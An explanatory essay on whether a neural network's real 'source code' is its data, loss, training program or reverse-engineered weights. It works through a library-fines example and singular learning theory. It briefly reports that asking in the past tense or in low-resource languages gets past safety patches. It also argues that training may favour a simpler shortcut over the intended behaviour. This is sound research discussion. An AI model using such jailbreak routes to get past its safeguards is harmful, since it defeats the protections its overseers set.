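# Software 2.0: are training data and loss a neural network's real source code?

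## What Software 2.0 claims and what source code does

Software 2.0 is a name for neural networks considered as a kind of software. It comes from Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, whose November 2017 essay *Software 2.0* described such networks as the start of a fundamental shift in how people write programs. Programmers write ordinary software, which the essay calls "Software 1.0", line by line. The developers of a neural network instead collect examples of the behavior they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network reproduces the examples well enough. The result runs on a computer like any other program, but it comes without the readable text that programmers usually work from.

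Karpathy proposed that a neural network's source code is its training data and the design of the network, and that the numbers produced by training are the compiled program. If the comparison holds, it suggests where to look for an explanation of why a network behaves as it does.

### A network that computes library fines

Suppose a library charges nothing for the first three days a book is late and 25 cents for each day after that. A clerk has five old receipts. Books 1 and 2 days late cost nothing, and books 5, 10 and 20 days late cost 50, 175 and 425 cents. These five pairs are the dataset. A very small neural network for the job computes

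fine = v × max(0, w × days + b)

The formula is the architecture, the pattern of operations that a designer chooses in advance. Real networks chain together many units like this one. The numbers w, b and v are the weights. Training adjusts them, and together with the architecture they determine what the network computes.

Weights usually start out random. Say they start at w = 1, b = 0 and v = 10, so that the network's charges for the five books are 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 cents. The developer picks a loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In a 2015 tutorial on recurrent networks, Karpathy described the loss as the place where developers express a preference about outputs. A common choice is the average squared difference from the right answers, which is 11,350 here.

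The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights to lower the loss. It is usually a form of gradient descent, which computes how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. For instance, raising v from 10 to 12 cuts the loss to 7,614. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

A run that reaches zero loss might end at w = 1, b = −3, v = 25, which is the library's rule, or at w = 5, b = −15, v = 5, which gives the same fine for every number of days. If the weights start with w = −1 and b = −1, the network outputs a fine of zero for all five books. No small change to any weight then alters the loss, so gradient descent never changes the weights. Which of these happens depends partly on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights or the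 order of the data. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, a guide to a tiny language model that Karpathy wrote, explains that the line setting the seed to 42 makes every run repeat the same "random" choices in the same order.

A programmer would skip all this and write the rule down, together with a cap that none of the five receipts happened to reach:

```c
/* Overdue fines in cents, as the library board set them. */
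#define GRACE 3      /* days nobody pays for */
#define RATE  25     /* cents for each day after that */
#define CAP   1000   /* about the price of a paperback */
int fine(int days) {
    if (days <= GRACE) return 0;
    int amount = (days - GRACE) * RATE;
    if (amount > CAP) return CAP;
    return amount;
}
```

Source code is the text a programmer writes and edits. A processor cannot run it directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary. The binary contains machine instructions but leaves out the comments and usually the names the programmer chose.

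### Two claims in one essay

Karpathy's essay makes two different claims about which part of a neural network corresponds to this text. One is that Software 2.0 "is written in neural network weights". A programmer who writes each line picks a single program from the space of possible programs. With a network, the developer only specifies constraints, such as a dataset of inputs and outputs, and a computer searches that space for a program that meets them. On this view, the weights are the code and the optimizer writes it. The abstract of a 2018 talk, in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, likewise describes an optimization writing the code, while datasets "indirectly influence" it. *Wasted large language models* (2026) cites Karpathy for the view that a network's weights encode the computer's instructions.

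The other claim appears in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2022) reproduced. In that passage, the source code consists of the dataset, which defines the desirable behavior, and the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton with the weights still to fill in. Training then "compiles the dataset into the binary". The weights, which were the program's language in the first claim, are the compiler's output in this one.

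Karpathy revised the essay. *Data ex machina*, Boykis's critical response from December 2017, and a blog that copied the opening in January 2018 both quote it as saying that Software 2.0 "is written in" weights. By fall 2019, the course notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* have a softer version, that it "can be written in much more abstract, human unfriendly language", with weights as the example. In a reader's 2021 summary, *Some of my notes from Andrej Karpathy’s Article on Medium here*, the developer specifies a "goal" where the early text had "constraints". The summary also adds the architecture, as a skeleton that marks out which programs to search. It paraphrases the source-and-binary passage too, so the essay contained that passage by July 2021. The early quotations come from other paragraphs, so they don't show when Karpathy wrote it.

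The softer wording makes the two claims easier to reconcile. Machine code is also a human-unfriendly language, and every compiled program is, in a loose sense, "written in" it. On that reading, the weights are like machine code, and a programmer would not call them source code.

The list of source materials omits the loss, although a goal for the program's behavior implies some criterion for judging candidate programs. The omission matters because the same dataset and architecture can produce different programs under different losses, even in the library example. Suppose the clerk finds a sixth receipt, with a fine of 1,000 cents for a book 60 days late. The one-unit network cannot fit all six receipts, so training must accept some errors to reduce others, and the loss determines which. With the average squared difference, the best available weights give a fine that starts on the first day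 and reaches about 338 cents at 20 days. With the average absolute difference, they give a fine that starts after two free days and reaches about 310 cents at 20 days.

A charitable explanation comes from the same passage, where Karpathy adds that architectures and training systems are becoming a standardized commodity, which leaves the data as the part developers actively work on. In 2017 the loss for an image classifier was close to boilerplate. Readers have still stressed different parts of the idea. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* describes it as programming by example, while The Gradient's *Software²* describes it as defining an objective function and optimizing a network against it. In a November 2025 restatement quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy stresses the objective, saying that developers specify objectives such as classification accuracy or reward functions, and gradient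 descent searches for networks that do well on them. Karpathy's *microgpt*, the guide to the tiny language model of that name, gives a longer list of what training and running one requires, including the optimizer and the training loop.

In June 2025 Karpathy added Software 3.0, arguing that large language models are a new kind of computer that people program in English. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Shawn Wang (2025) wrote that "Prompts are now Programs". A prompt steers weights that training has already produced, so Software 3.0 does not change the question of where those weights come from.

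### What programmers use source code for

Source code does at least four jobs, and the ten lines above do all of them. Asking which part of a network "is" the source assumes that source code does only one job.

People can read source code. Anyone who knows a little C can see that the library gives three free days. Boykis argues against Karpathy that the best way to understand software is to know how someone wrote it and to have the source at hand. Three weights are still readable with some effort, since −b/w gives the free days and v × w gives the rate, but billions are much harder to read. People can read a dataset one row at a time, but Karpathy concedes that biases in training data are very hard to examine when there are millions of examples.

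Source code is also where programmers make changes, which is the role that matters most in software licensing. To raise the cap, the programmer edits one number and recompiles, and every fine below the old cap stays the same. Network developers edit their data in a similar way. Full Stack Deep Learning lists correcting labels, flagging examples that look mislabeled, and settling disagreements between labelers as part of this work. After changing the data, developers either retrain from scratch or fine-tune, which means training the finished network further on a smaller dataset. But edits to the data also affect the network's outputs for examples the developer didn't edit. The sixth receipt was an attempt to add the cap, and under squared error it also lowered the 20-day fine from 425 cents to 338, though nobody had changed that row. A second unit in the architecture would have let the network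 fit the cap without changing the other fines.

Source code also determines what the program does. The ten lines set the fine for a book 60 days late, even if nobody has ever returned one that late, but the original five receipts do not. The one-unit network that fits those receipts perfectly charges 1,425 cents at 60 days, because nothing in its training data indicated a cap. In the field's terms, 12 days late is in-distribution, meaning similar to the training inputs, while 60 days is out-of-distribution, meaning a kind of input that training left out. Stephen Merity, who blogs as Smerity, raises the same difficulty about inductive program synthesis, the task of producing a program from input-output examples. A program can match every example and still go wrong on an edge case that the author of the examples never thought to include.

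Finally, source code records what somebody intended. The name GRACE and the remark about the price of a paperback don't affect any fine, and the compiler discards them, but the next programmer can learn from them which numbers are policy and why the cap is set where it is. Receipts record what the library charged, including any mistakes at the desk. So a dataset contains evidence of intent, often good evidence, mixed with accidents that training will reproduce just as readily. Much of the intent stays with the people who prepared the data. Boykis thinks a computer can take over only two of six steps in building a network, the design and the training, which leaves people to collect the data, clean it, select features and evaluate the result.

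### Compiling and training

The word "compiles" implies that the output must preserve the meaning of the source. For every number of days, the binary must return the fine that the ten lines define. Compilers may rearrange the work, but *Generative Software Engineering* (2024) describes the purpose of such optimization as saving time or space without changing what the program does. If binaries from two compilers returned different fines for 60 days, at least one of the compilers would have a bug.

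The promise has gaps. Past about 86 million days, the multiplication in line seven overflows a 32-bit integer. The C standard doesn't define what happens then, so two correct compilers may produce different results. But the standard specifies where such gaps lie, so programmers can avoid them. In training, every input missing from the data is a gap, and nobody has a list of those inputs.

Training does not guarantee the right answer on inputs that the data do cover, either. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (2021) describes a network trained to imitate an ordinary program, llvm-mca, which estimates how fast a processor will run a piece of machine code. The network's predictions differ from llvm-mca's by less than 10%, which may be good enough for a stand-in, but a compiler whose binaries were off by several percent would be useless.

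Training still resembles compiling in one respect. Given the same data, architecture, loss, optimizer and seed, and arithmetic carried out in the same order, it gives the same weights every time, so the full recipe determines the binary. But this is a weaker property than preserving meaning. A programmer can work out the correct fine from the ten lines by hand and check the binary against it. Five receipts and a training recipe don't specify a correct fine for 60 days, so the trained network's answer can't be checked that way.

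Karpathy also calls training "search", which seems a better description than compilation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats a network as a program with adjustable parameters that gradient-based optimization sets, and it doesn't use the compiler analogy either.

### Two things to want from interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and under the analogy it has two possible aims. One is reverse engineering, which means working out from the finished weights which computation a network performs. Given w = 5, b = −15 and v = 5, dividing 15 by w gives the three free days, and multiplying w by v gives the 25 cents a day. In a larger network, researchers often find a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

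A training explanation is an account of why training on certain data with a certain loss produced that computation. For the fines network, the account would be roughly that there is no cap because no receipt went past 20 days, and because a single unit could not represent one anyway.

Achieving one aim does not achieve the other. Someone who reads the weights correctly learns that the cap is missing but may not know why. Knowing the receipts, the architecture and the loss, but not the seed, isn't enough to tell whether training found the library's rule or got stuck at the start and produced a network that charges nobody anything. If the dataset were source code in all four respects, its owner would seldom need to reverse engineer the weights, just as programmers seldom disassemble binaries whose source they have. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who has long worked on recovering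 algorithms from weights, uses the same analogy but assigns its parts differently.

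## Three answers to the question of what a network's source is

Karpathy said a network's source code is its dataset and architecture. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording say it is the short program that sets up the network and trains it. Olah thinks a network has no source code until somebody works one out from the weights. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, draws her comparisons from biology rather than software, and argues that people who look only at a finished network are likely to misread it.

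### The program that does the training

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognize objects in photographs. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

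Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on two premises. The first is that people understand a system only when they have a compact description of it, which lets them make variants and apply the idea to new problems. The second is that the training program is compact, while the trained network isn't and perhaps can't be. It follows that, at least for now, people understand a network best through the rules by which it learns. Their recommendation is aimed at neuroscience, where they want researchers to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

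They support the second premise by comparing two board games. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, which has more than 10 to the power of 10^48 possible games, and a rule that eliminated half of them would hardly help. The number of possible games is weak evidence, though. In Nim, players take objects from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins. With big enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet a player can win from every winnable position with one rule, which is to leave an even number of ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary.

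Their evidence from networks is more relevant. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks weren't readable. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world, which is full of facts that nobody could deduce from a principle. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones.

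So whether the argument holds depends on the task. It fails for library fines, where the rule takes ten lines and a program to train the three-weight network would probably take more. Lillicrap and Kording allow for such cases, and give the example of the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady as the head moves, which is simple enough to model directly.

The obvious objection is that the 100 lines leave out the dataset. The same lines produce an animal classifier when run on photographs of animals and something else when run on X-rays. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and write that "the bulk of the information" for a working model comes from the world and that papers on such systems only give pointers to the data from which training extracts it. They also don't think reading the data would help much, since a person who heard a description of every image and label still wouldn't grasp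 the whole. They think people do understand how the network came about.

That is a reasonable defense of a claim about understanding, but it doesn't make the 100 lines source code, and Lillicrap and Kording never call them that. The lines are readable and a good place to make changes. Lillicrap and Kording note that someone who receives only an architecture and its weights can do little beyond the original task, whereas someone who knows the learning rule and the loss can adapt the system to other tasks. But the lines don't determine what the network does. If a classifier mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, the explanation has to come from the training photographs or the weights, because nothing in the 100 lines concerns beaches.

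If the description includes the dataset, it is close to Karpathy's answer but no longer compact. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that Lillicrap and Kording use as an example, has about 60 million weights, which take up about 240 megabytes. Its 1.2 million training images, uncompressed at 256 by 256 pixels, take up about 236 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about a mathematical theory of training because researchers can record every weight and gradient along the way, but they concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". The theory they expect would mostly describe coarse statistics, such as average performance, so it would probably not explain the cow.

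### No source until somebody constructs one

Olah gave a different version of the analogy in a June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The first two columns below follow the essay's table, and the third applies the analogy to the fines network when a book is five days late. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A virtual machine is a program that runs other programs as a processor would.

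| Ordinary program | Neural network | Fines network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | w = 1, b = −3, v = 25 |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | v × max(0, w × days + b) |
| Program state or memory | Activations | 2, the value of max(0, w × days + b) |
| Variable | Neuron, or a direction that combines several | Days past the grace period |

Olah treats the weights as the binary, as Karpathy does in his source-and-binary passage. But Karpathy counted the architecture as part of the source, while Olah treats it as the machine that the binary runs on. Olah's table has no row for source code.

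Olah explained the gap in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software engineers start with a goal, write source code, and compile it into a binary. Training goes directly from an objective to weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The goal of interpretability is therefore to turn the weights into something like source code for the first time.

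This argument assumes that source code has to spell out the steps of a computation. But in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a programmer describes the wanted records and the database software decides how to find them. If an SQL query is source code, then the lack of a step-by-step text between objective and weights doesn't prove that a network has no source. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an SQL query defines which records are correct for a given database, while five receipts leave open what the fine is at 60 days.

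Lillicrap and Kording's work suggests another objection, that there may be no readable program to construct. Olah agrees that nobody should expect a short one. In the talk, Olah compares the job to reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, with no prior knowledge of it, and guesses that any interesting network is harder. The disagreement is over whether people can still understand a network from a very long description. No programmer can keep a whole operating system in mind, but programmers find and fix its faults by studying one part at a time. If the parts of a network can also be studied separately, its incompressibility makes the work long but not hopeless. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find a useful language for describing trained networks, but they say people should be able to use it to write a strong network directly, without training.

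Olah starts from the weights because testing can't cover every possible input. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels allows about 10^30 images. A program's code describes its behavior on every input without listing the inputs, and a network's weights are a finite description in the same sense.

Dividing the network into parts is the hard step. Someone reverse engineering a binary has to decide which stretches of memory hold which variables, then what each variable means. The fines network has only one activation to name, and even that is 2 with one set of weights and 10 with the other. In larger networks, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the talk, Olah attributes this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Small artificial networks can fit five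 features into two dimensions this way. Olah expected the value of interpretability for safety to depend largely on solving this problem.

Olah's answer to an audience question complicates his position. He said that turning weights into code did not mean producing something like Python, and that "the weights are the code." The most understandable account of a neuron that detects cars is its weights, which connect it to window detectors near the top and wheel detectors near the bottom. Researchers mainly add the names. The result is closer to an annotated binary than to source code. People can read it and perhaps edit it, but it doesn't record what anyone wanted, such as a cap on fines.

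Two industry teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to developing AI safely. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, now favors research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work currently needs, so they don't settle whether full reverse engineering is possible.

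Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is more hopeful and thinks that much of the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence for superposition. Part of the essay, which comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, is about the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related Goodfire result in which discarding the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised a language model's loss by only 2.9%.

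Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first constructing new units. The InceptionV1 result also gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording, since changing the training program made the weights much more readable while the data stayed the same.

### The history of training

Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, uses its title as a name for methods that examine a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She opens with an example from biology. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host. Saphra argues that people would have struggled to realize the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved.

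She argues that a finished network contains structures with different kinds of history. Some do what they appear to do. Others were useful early in training but have since lost their function, like the human tailbone, and others are side effects that never had one. Researchers who see only the final weights can tell a pleasing story about any of them. Programmers have a similar problem with dead code, leftover lines that no longer do anything, and they often check a project's version history to learn why a line is there. Checkpoints are the closest thing a network has to a version history, but they lack the programmers' notes.

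Saphra's examples include the finding that language models give similar internal representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. This could mean that the models process sentences hierarchically, phrase within phrase, or only that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Both explanations fit the finished model. Saphra thinks the hierarchical one is more credible for some models because they learn local patterns first, then learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from short phrases they have already learned.

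In another example, she and her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which differed in how they handled new kinds of input. They suspected that some runs had become trapped, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster. The researchers could not have distinguished between the two explanations using the final weights alone.

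Researchers can test a finished network by switching parts of it off, but Saphra sees two problems with relying on this. Such edits may miss interactions between parts, and they put the network into states it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically for unrelated reasons. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though they look like something the network needs.

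Defenders of reverse engineering can reasonably reply that two networks with the same architecture and identical weights behave identically, however they were trained. So the training history can't add any fact about what the finished network computes that is missing from the weights. A complete account of the weights would show what the cat neurons contribute. It would not show that training goes better without them, because that is a fact about training and not about the finished network.

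Saphra's case is therefore strongest as a point about evidence. Nobody has a complete account of a large network, and its training history can help researchers choose between incomplete accounts. She also concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, and that causal claims, including some that researchers base on watching training, need interventions.

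Saphra also coauthored a more ambitious paper, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes developers for patching unwanted behavior after training when they should ask why it developed. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the underlying bias in place.

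They want a theory of training, and propose three abilities as signs of progress toward one. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins. They should be able to intervene when a run is heading toward a bad result. They should also be able to design training, by choosing the properties they want in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces them. Prediction already works fairly well for the loss, which developers can forecast from a model's size and its computing budget. It doesn't yet work for details such as which passages a large model will memorize.

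One of their open problems bears on whether data can serve as source code. Suppose developers want an image generator to depict women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labor statistics. Training it on images that show women at that rate is not enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method achieves the target. Developers therefore can't count on getting a given rate in the output by setting it in the data, the way a programmer can raise a charge to 30 cents a day by changing RATE from 25 to 30.

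Biderman and colleagues list four views opposed to theirs. One, which they call engineering sufficiency, holds that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. They reply that these methods work, but that without a predictive theory developers can't anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. Others doubt that a theory is possible, because networks are too complex or training too random. Biderman and colleagues answer that even partial theories have made useful predictions, and that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with randomness. This seems right for averages, but a theory of gases predicts pressure, not the path of one molecule, and asking about a single bad answer is more like asking about the molecule. Lillicrap and Kording raise a similar doubt about brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable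 and neurons may not be.

A third opposing view is that AI systems can take over the research, and that people need not understand the findings as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues reply that this only produces models faster, while the ways they fail remain poorly understood. Their reply is weaker if the automated research yields theories that people can read and test.

Finally, safety pragmatists say that deployment can't wait for deeper understanding. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame the habit of patching for recurring failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They cite good evidence that the patches are brittle, including studies in which users got past them by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with few online resources. It is less clear whether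 better-designed training would prevent such failures, because nobody can yet design training in the way they ask for.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists had a similar dispute. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started its migration on the night of August 25, and he gave four answers. The bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter. It had inherited a disposition to migrate, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacked. The shortening days had made it ready to leave. A cold air mass passed over that day.

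Mayr called the bird's readiness and the cold air proximate causes, because they acted on this bird at the time. The winter food shortage and the inherited disposition were ultimate causes, which had shaped the species through natural selection. A complete explanation needs both kinds. Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments if they had noticed that one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones.

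In the fines network, the weights are the proximate cause of the uncapped charge at 60 days, and the receipts are the ultimate cause. Olah wants to understand the weights and Saphra wants to know how the receipts shaped them, so to that extent their aims don't conflict. Saphra says in the Quanta interview that most researchers try to find out how a model works, while she tries to find out why it works that way. Lillicrap and Kording also favor the study of learning, but largely because they think we may not be able to understand the mechanisms.

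Several recent papers treat these approaches as compatible. Simon and colleagues compare the reverse engineering of networks to biology and their own theory of training to physics, and expect each to help the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Saphra and Biderman, compares six approaches to interpretability and finds none preferable for every purpose. It also lists different standards of success for different approaches. Researchers who seek complete mechanisms ask whether an explanation is faithful to the network and lets people predict its outputs. Those who study models over time ask whether they can forecast behavior and change it by intervening in training.

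Biologists have since found that Mayr's two kinds of cause can't always be cleanly separated. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, accept that the warbler is an easy case, because migration doesn't alter the seasons. The peacock's tail is a harder case, because peahens' preferences select for showier tails, and the tails in turn affect which preferences selection favors. Peahens' choices are therefore both a proximate mechanism and part of the evolutionary explanation.

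Training has this feature too. In the library example, one run got stuck at a fine of zero because of what the network computed at the start, which is a fact about its mechanism. The mixing goes further in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions generate the experience it trains on. In such cases, a training explanation has to include some reverse engineering of the half-trained network.

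It isn't even clear which biological process training resembles. Saphra compares it to evolution. Lillicrap and Kording compare it to learning within one lifetime, with the training program in the role of the genes. Mayr counts an individual's development as a proximate cause, so under Lillicrap and Kording's comparison the receipts would be proximate causes too. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen avoided this difficulty in 1963 by asking separately about an animal's mechanisms, its development, the function of its behavior and its evolution, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts those four questions to AI. For networks, the safest approach is probably to ask what the finished weights compute and how training produced them, without deciding whether training is more like development or evolution.

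Separating the questions leaves two disagreements. Saphra claims that researchers who ignore training history will sometimes get the mechanism wrong, as with the cat neurons, and dividing the work between "how" and "why" doesn't answer that objection. She also differs from Lillicrap and Kording about what there is to know about training. Their 100 lines of code are the same in every run, but Saphra thinks small accidents early in a run can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers. If she is right, even someone who knows the program and all the data may be unable to explain the network a particular run produced.

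## What the mathematics says about how data and loss select a solution

Even if the training program and the data don't determine which network a run produces, it would help to know which networks are likely. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, includes the question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data. The best-developed answer comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has worked on for more than two decades. It gives the odds of one solution against another from their losses, their complexity and the amount of data. These odds apply to an idealized kind of learning, and researchers still dispute how well they carry over to gradient descent.

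### Many weights for one dataset

Even the three-weight fines network can represent the library's rule with more than one set of weights, and larger networks have more redundancy of this sort. A network that includes the library's cap needs two units:

fine = 25 × max(0, days − 3) − 25 × max(0, days − 43)

The first unit adds 25 cents for every day after the third. The second cancels that increase after day 43, when the fine has reached 1,000 cents. Swapping the two units along with their weights leaves every fine unchanged. A layer of ten different units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

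Those duplicates are harmless because they are all the same program, but different programs can also fit the data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem underspecification. No receipt in the original five goes past 20 days, so the two-unit network fits them perfectly whether its second unit switches on at 43 days, at 30 days or never. The loss is zero in all three cases, so if training finds one of them more often, something other than the loss must be responsible. In singular learning theory, the proposed reason is how many settings of the weights produce each solution.

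### The posterior over weights

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of searching for a single best one. It starts with a prior, which gives these probabilities before any data arrive. The bell curve from which training often draws its starting weights could serve as the prior. Bayesian learning then multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting assigns to the observed data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

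The loss enters because many common losses are negative logarithms of probabilities. If L is a network's average loss on n examples, the network assigns the whole dataset a probability of exp(−nL), so

posterior(weights) ∝ prior(weights) × exp(−n × L(weights))

Small differences in loss add up across examples. A network whose average loss per example is higher by 0.0001 assigns a dataset of 100,000 examples a probability about 22,000 times lower.

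The weights vary continuously, so any exact setting has probability zero and the comparison has to be between regions. Integrating the right-hand side over all the weights near a solution gives that region's share of the posterior, up to a constant factor. The negative logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, F, so lower free energy means a larger share. A region can have low free energy because its best loss is low, or because it contains many settings whose loss is close to that best loss.

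### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second of these. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a network has three weights, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum in every direction. The acceptable weights then fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^1.5, so λ is 1.5, half the number of weights.

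The fines network also has three weights, but its coefficient at the library's rule is only 1. Doubling w and b while halving v leaves every fine unchanged, so the weights can move freely in one direction and only the other two restrict the volume. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is half as far from the best. For the fines network, halving the permitted error halves the volume, so specifying the weights takes one more bit.

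Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular, which gives the theory its name. Classical approximations assume that the loss forms a bowl around a single best setting, but in a neural network it usually doesn't. Directions can also be partly free. If the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance along some direction, that direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added to each step. They start it at the trained weights, keep it near them, and measure how much the loss rises on average. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), researchers have made such estimates for large networks, and changes in λ over training coincide with qualitative changes in behavior.

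### Comparing two solutions

With n examples, weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum have little posterior probability, because exp(−nL) falls off quickly beyond that point. The volume that counts is therefore about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying it by exp(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here log is the natural logarithm. Watanabe's theorem makes the approximation precise under certain technical conditions. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which grow no faster than log log n and include the effect of the prior.

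The log-odds of solution A over solution B are the difference between their free energies, F(B) − F(A):

log-odds of A over B ≈ n × (L(B) − L(A)) + (λ(B) − λ(A)) × log n

Suppose B's loss is 0.0001 lower than A's, and A's coefficient is 5 lower than B's. With 100,000 examples, the loss term favors B by 10 and the complexity term favors A by about 58, so A wins. With 1,000,000 examples, the differences are 100 and about 69, so B wins. The two differences are equal at about 671,000 examples.

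The architecture, the loss and the kind of example are the same throughout, so the amount of data alone changes which program is preferred. This is one way a dataset differs from a written specification, where repeating a requirement ten times adds nothing.

If two solutions have equal losses, the complexity term favors the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet reason this way about networks that can learn either of two rules for classifying strings of parentheses. If the coefficients are equal too, as with the library's cap, the formula favors neither solution. Whether the second unit switches on at 43 days or never, it contributes nothing on the five receipts, so its three weights are free to vary and λ is 1 in both cases. Because the receipts contain no trace of a cap, the theory can't recover it from them, and the odds of a cap depend on the prior, meaning how often randomly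 drawn weights include one.

### Why a perfect specification may not be enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base an argument about alignment on the free energy formula. They define alignment as the problem of making sure an AI system tries to do what a person wants. Most current methods, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or training on human preferences, change the data that a model in effect trains on, and change its internal structure only indirectly. So two models can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently in untested situations.

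Better data may not solve this, even if the dataset is so thorough that only the intended behavior reaches the lowest loss. In the worked example, B is the intended behavior and A is a simpler shortcut that almost always complies with the data. At 100,000 examples, A is still more likely than B, even though B alone has the lowest loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers who want to program models through data need to understand how patterns in the data produce structure in the model.

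The example shows that this kind of failure is possible in Bayesian learning, but how common it is depends on numbers that nobody has measured for real models. Large language models train on trillions of words, and n grows much faster than log n, but a shortcut can still be favored at that scale if it fails only in rare situations. With 10 trillion examples, a coefficient lower by 1,000 adds about 30,000 to the shortcut's log-odds. If the shortcut fails once in a billion examples and adds one unit of loss each time, the loss term subtracts only 10,000, so the shortcut is still favored. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, so the loss term is even less likely to outweigh the advantage of a lower coefficient.

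Like Biderman and colleagues, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objections that trial and error is enough and that a theory may be impossible. They answer the first with the example of steam engines. Tinkerers built these successfully until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. The comparison is a fair reason to want some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. To the second objection, they reply that simple methods have already found interpretable structure in large models, though they admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

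### Working backward from structure to data

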